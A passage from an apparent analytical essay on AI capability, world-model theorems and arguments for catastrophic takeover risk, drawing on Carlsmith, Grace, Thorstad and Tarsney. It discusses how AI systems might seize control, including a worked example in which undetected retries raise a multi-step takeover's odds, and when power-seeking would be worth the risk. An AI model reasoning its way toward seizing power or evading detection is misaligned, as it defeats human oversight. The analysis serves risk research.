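The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see everything, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 describes a perfect agent.

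The proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways, by having the door open at most 20 times in 100 pushes or by having it open more than 20 times, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. If it chooses "more than 20", but chooses "at most 40" when the dividing line is 40, the probability is probably between 20 and 40 per cent. Further choices narrow the range. If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

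√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent with p = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as it could be, the limit rises to 9.2 points. Longer goals lower the limit, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments they can only partly observe. An exception is an agent that pursues only immediate results, which can be perfect at its goals without its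 choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, so it doesn't prove that the agent searches. Gleave gives the example of a lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. We could recover the door's probability by querying this table, but its answers would all be stored in advance. Any search would have happened earlier, when somebody filled in the table.

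Such a table would be impossibly large for a rich environment, so a real network with the same competence must have compressed it. Search is one plausible way to do this, based on Hubinger and colleagues' argument. Another is to use rules of thumb that each cover many goals, and the theorem applies equally to both.

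## Which capability the risk arguments need

The main arguments for catastrophic risk from AI depend much more on what a system can do than on whether it does so by searching or by following rules of thumb. Some of these arguments require a system to be better than people at nearly everything, while others require it to be better only at a few tasks that bring power.

### Four versions of the premise

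In 2020 Richard Ngo set out the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build much more intelligent AI agents whose goals conflict with their own, humans could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo explains in the conclusion that "much more intelligent" means much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.

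The risk arguments depend on an AI system's skill at the tasks by which people maintain their control, not on a single measure of capability. General skill matters only if it carries over to those tasks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows why a higher place on a scale of intelligence isn't enough. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice.

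Carlsmith's own argument uses a threshold in certain domains. Its systems must have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
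- Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo Zero plans, but winning at Go brings no such power, and its model of the world covers only the board. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist might have the advanced capability without the other two properties.

Carlsmith explicitly avoids relying on "optimization power" or a general ability to achieve objectives. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He accepts that this has many dimensions, but thinks comparisons are still possible, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. That is right when the gap is wide, but it wouldn't settle the choice between a city flat and a farmhouse. The argument involves a contest with humanity only at a later step,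 where power-seeking by AI systems grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. This step counts the efforts of all the systems together, so no single system has to defeat humanity.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting and steering. Predicting means working out what will happen. Steering, which is close to goal-pursuit capability, means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a system that is much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind, except where humans are already near the limit of possible performance. This definition doesn't require a single score, since someone could compare the system with humans one problem at a time. Their risk argument also requires the superintelligence to win against opponents, because they expect it to defeat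 any attempt to stop it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* also starts from systems that at least match every human at nearly all tasks. It describes two ways for systems with bad goals to take control, which need different capabilities. A system could destroy humanity quickly if it were far more capable than humanity as a whole, or if a mind only slightly better than a human one could invent some very destructive technology. Otherwise, AI systems could gain control gradually by acquiring more money and influence than people do on average. For that they would need a lasting, though perhaps not very large, advantage in ordinary competition.

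Such arguments need AI systems to have great skill at tasks useful for gaining power, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest calling "supercapability". They also mention two ways that AI systems could become powerful without it. Software is easy to copy, so many merely capable systems could cooperate. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. In both cases, one system's score would be a poor measure of the danger.

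### From ability to control

All four arguments need AI systems to prevail over people who resist, and a system could be better than any one person at pursuing goals without being able to do that. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, points out that people get most of their power from one another. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. A system somewhat cleverer than a human therefore shouldn't be expected to match what a whole society achieves. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff.

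The number of copies could change this. Suppose a similar project takes 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years. One AI system that works twice as fast as the average staff member would need 150,000 years. A million copies would need about eight weeks if the work could be divided perfectly among them. In practice it would take longer, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and factories take time to build. Still, the total amount of AI labour matters far more than whether each system is two or three times as good as a person.

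Grace thinks that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with each other. But a person's power also depends on having a job, property, legal rights and people who listen, and society could deny these to AI systems. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats access as separate from capability. A model with the same abilities is much less dangerous in an isolated test than when it can use tools and talk to the public.

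Among people, intelligence seems to bring only a modest advantage. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. One of her readers replied that such studies rarely look beyond 130, where many of the very richest people may be. People may also be too alike for the comparison to reveal much, but Grace doubts this because human ability varies widely in at least some activities. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while rough guesses put the gap between amateur and random play at 400 to 2,800 points. This evidence counts against assuming that a small lead in intelligence is enough to win. It is weaker evidence about a very large lead, because none of it covers a mind far outside the human range.

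The people resisting would have AI as well. Grace notes that an AI agent that makes pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in 2022. She expects built-in abilities to help most with quick, frequent tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large investment has time to use a calculator. A reader objected that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. This seems likely wherever the person only slows things down, but is less clear where the person contributes by being trusted, for instance by a bank or an army.

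Grace also applies the risk argument to corporations. They can do far more than any individual, their goals differ from most people's, and they seek power, yet few people expect them to end human control of the world. Carlsmith replies that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A corporation made up entirely of AI systems would lack both restraints. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the simple premise. The AI corporation is dangerous because it lacks those restraints, and outperforming every individual human is not enough to show that a system lacks them.

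Some tasks may also leave little room to do better than people. Nobody can win at noughts and crosses more often than a careful human does, and Grace suspects that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. In a contest, however, a slight advantage may be enough to win. One of her readers gives the example of a slightly better military tactic that defeats a nation. A system's score on tasks with a fixed maximum could therefore level off while its chance of beating an opponent kept rising.

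### Acting against people who respond

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish task capability from strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate how others will react, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when an action fails. Strategic competence also differs from Carlsmith's strategic awareness, which is knowledge of what power makes possible. Someone can understand why it would be useful to control a company and still be very bad at winning over its board.

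Most tests of AI measure task capability. Mathematical problems and software tests don't change in response to what the system does. Even in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people talking to the AI had no particular reason to thwart it. A system could do very well in all these tests and still plan badly against opponents who hide information, set traps and change the rules.

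Suppose that taking control requires ten successful steps in a row, and that any failure alerts people, who then shut the system down. A system that succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time has a 0.6 per cent chance of completing all ten. Raising its success rate to 90 per cent increases the chance to 35 per cent. But if the weaker system can fail once at each step unnoticed and try again, its chance rises from 0.6 to about 17 per cent, although it is no better at any of the steps. The risk therefore depends on how well people detect failures as well as on how capable the system is.

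The two kinds of competence may still go together. Sienicki and Sienicki say they can overlap, and the evidence for one main factor in test scores suggests that a model that improves at most tasks may also improve at strategy. Testing strategy separately is still useful in practice, because if a model improved at one without the other, tests without opponents would not show it.

### Whether a capable system would try

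A system also has to want control, or at least act as if it did. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising it a "pseudo-agent". Perfect maximisation takes too much computation for any real system, so people are pseudo-agents too. She imagines a weaker pseudo-agent, a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house very reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep houses tidy, let alone seizing resources to do so.

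Such a robot would do well on a test of goal-pursuit capability in ordinary houses. To reveal the difference, a tester would have to offer it an unusual opportunity, such as a way to stop anybody from entering the house. A reader argues that competition will favour stronger agents, since a system told to accumulate money should earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Grace's post anticipates this argument. Customers also suffer the damage when a system pursues a badly specified goal too hard, so the most profitable system may stop well short of maximising. AI Impacts makes a similar point about horses, which are probably more useful than they would be if they zealously pursued some objective.

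The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that things like money and survival are useful for almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this idea combines claims of very different strength. Power may well help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The risk argument requires the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

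Showing that a system has imperfect goals doesn't show that it is dangerous. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not dangerously so. Thorstad argues that the risk argument needs systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else so strongly that it outweighs everything. He doubts that training will produce such systems, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is only weak evidence of how it would act, since agents that can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat when a task gives them the chance.

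Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is to be expected. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, is about the many ways to assign rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, or stay on and choose between two rooms, and it stays wherever it goes. Suppose shutdown and the two rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six orders, and staying on is best in the other four. In this sense, keeping options open is best under most reward functions.

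Thorstad replies by adding a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If ten of these replace the shutdown state in the simplified case, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve assignments, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is false, because a sensible agent would see that the ten states are all alike, then counting states was a poor way to predict behaviour. This seems decisive against the counting argument, but it doesn't answer the argument that a system with a particular goal, such as delivering parcels, can't deliver any after people have switched it off.

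Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises the "wise fool problem". The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them as simple learners that can't appreciate any reason not to do so. The force of this objection depends largely on which capability is meant. Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at finding means to an end, and holds that it can go with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues describe an objection by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that only a richer intelligence, one able to reflect on its own goals, would threaten humanity, and that such an intelligence would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their aims in this way.

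### When power is worth the risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case for instrumental convergence. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, and treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. An agent with unknown goals will then tend to prefer some kinds of power, but no complete ranking of options by power can predict what it will choose.

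For example, an agent might have two ways to influence which of four outcomes occurs. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that objects to only one outcome can always avoid it with the first option, but only five times in six with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it a third of the time with the first option and half the time with the second. The two agents therefore disagree about which option gives them more useful power, and an observer who doesn't know their goals can't tell which they will choose.

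These disagreements matter less when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want such power. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

Capability therefore affects both whether a system could take control and whether trying would be worthwhile. Suppose a system assigns full control a utility of 1 and a failed attempt a utility of 0. If ordinary work already gives it 0.7, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 70 per cent. If ordinary work gives it only 0.2, a 21 per cent chance is enough. Grace observes that taking over the universe would in principle help with her romantic life, but would take an absurd amount of effort. It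 would be easier for a much more capable system, but nobody has shown how much easier it would have to be to make an attempt worthwhile.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza any other friend suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. People and AI systems with conflicting goals wouldn't defer to each other like this, so any power one side gained would come at least partly at the other's expense.

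### Equal scores and different worries

Where a capability comes from affects how it may go wrong. Suppose a courier company tests three AI systems that plan its deliveries, and with each, 95 per cent of parcels arrive on time.

| System | Its target | The main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network with a hand-designed planner | People wrote it down | The network may misjudge how well a plan meets the target |
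| Network with a learned internal optimiser | Testers have to infer it | It may differ from the score used in training |
| Better-trained network with no planner | It may not have one | The score doesn't reveal whether it searches or follows rules of thumb |

The planner's target, to maximise parcels delivered on time, is written in a line of code that anyone can read, and anyone can object that it ignores speeding. The network estimates each route's chance of success. Suppose that in a new city it gives one route in a hundred a 99 per cent chance when the true figure is 60. If the planner compares ten routes, there is about a 10 per cent chance that they include an overrated one. If it compares a thousand, they almost certainly do, and the planner will pick an overrated route. More search then makes the results worse, even though the target is correct. The company can fix this by checking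 the estimates against actual arrival times.

The learned optimiser might be searching for ways to empty the van by the end of the day. In the trial, customers were always at home, so the quickest way to do this was to deliver everything. When customers go on holiday, the system leaves their parcels on the pavement. More time to search makes it better at emptying the van, and correcting its traffic estimates won't change that aim. Testers have to create cases where emptying the van conflicts with delivering the parcels, and they may not think of the right ones. Bales and colleagues describe a real system that learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and went on collecting them where there were no monsters. This shows that a learned aim can persist when it is no longer useful, though it doesn't prove that the system searched internally.

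The third system delivered 80 per cent of parcels on time at first and 95 per cent after more training. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show what the network learned. If the network learned rules of thumb that fit the streets in the trial, it will probably just perform worse in a new city. But it may also have developed a search like the second system's. A simple training score doesn't rule that out, as Thorstad warns, and neither does the lack of a planner.

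None of these differences would make a system less dangerous once it could defeat people who resisted it. They matter earlier, when people are trying to predict what a system will do and can still correct it. The company can rewrite the planner's target in a minute, but it would have to retrain the learned optimiser and then test again whether the target had changed.

### When one number may be enough

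A single measure of capability can still be useful. If one system beats another at every relevant task, it scores higher however the tasks are weighted, and a very wide lead in general ability comes close to this. If an AI system were far ahead of human organisations in research, strategy, persuasion and engineering, its score on each task would hardly matter, even if people remained better at a few things like judging poetry.

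A rough number may also be good enough for setting a policy threshold. The legal limit on blood alcohol is a poor guide to how badly a particular person will drive, but it is easy to check and catches many dangerous drivers. Suppose a law requires detailed safety tests for any AI model that scores above 150 on some index. Of twenty models, ten score above 150, including all four that are dangerous. Six models are then tested unnecessarily, which may be acceptable. The threshold fails if one of the dangerous models is a specialist that scores 140, and on Carlsmith's premise, great skill in a few domains can be enough to make a model dangerous. An index is therefore safer when a high score in any power-related domain also triggers the tests. A limit on perplexity could miss dangerous models in the same way.

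Sienicki and Sienicki express how far AI has outgrown human control as the capability of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but add that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even with agreed measures, a growing gap wouldn't prove that control had failed, because the safeguards might have been much stronger than they needed to be. A constant gap could also have been unsafe all along.

Contests between AI systems and teams of people could provide better evidence. Researchers could run simulated markets, negotiations and security exercises, and give the people good AI tools and strong incentives to win. If a general index predicted the winners of new kinds of contest as accurately as separate scores for strategy, persuasion and research did, that would support using a single number. If systems with the same index score had very different records in the contests, that would be evidence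 against it.

Similar contests could test whether greater ability leads to control. The researchers could give the human teams two, ten or a hundred times as much money, or let them decide what the AI was allowed to access. If more capable systems kept winning despite these disadvantages, Grace's doubts about intelligence would look much weaker. If people could win with modest advantages in money or access, a lead in task scores would be a poor reason to expect a takeover. The contests would not show whether people would trust an AI and hand over control themselves, because the players would know they may be facing a hostile one.
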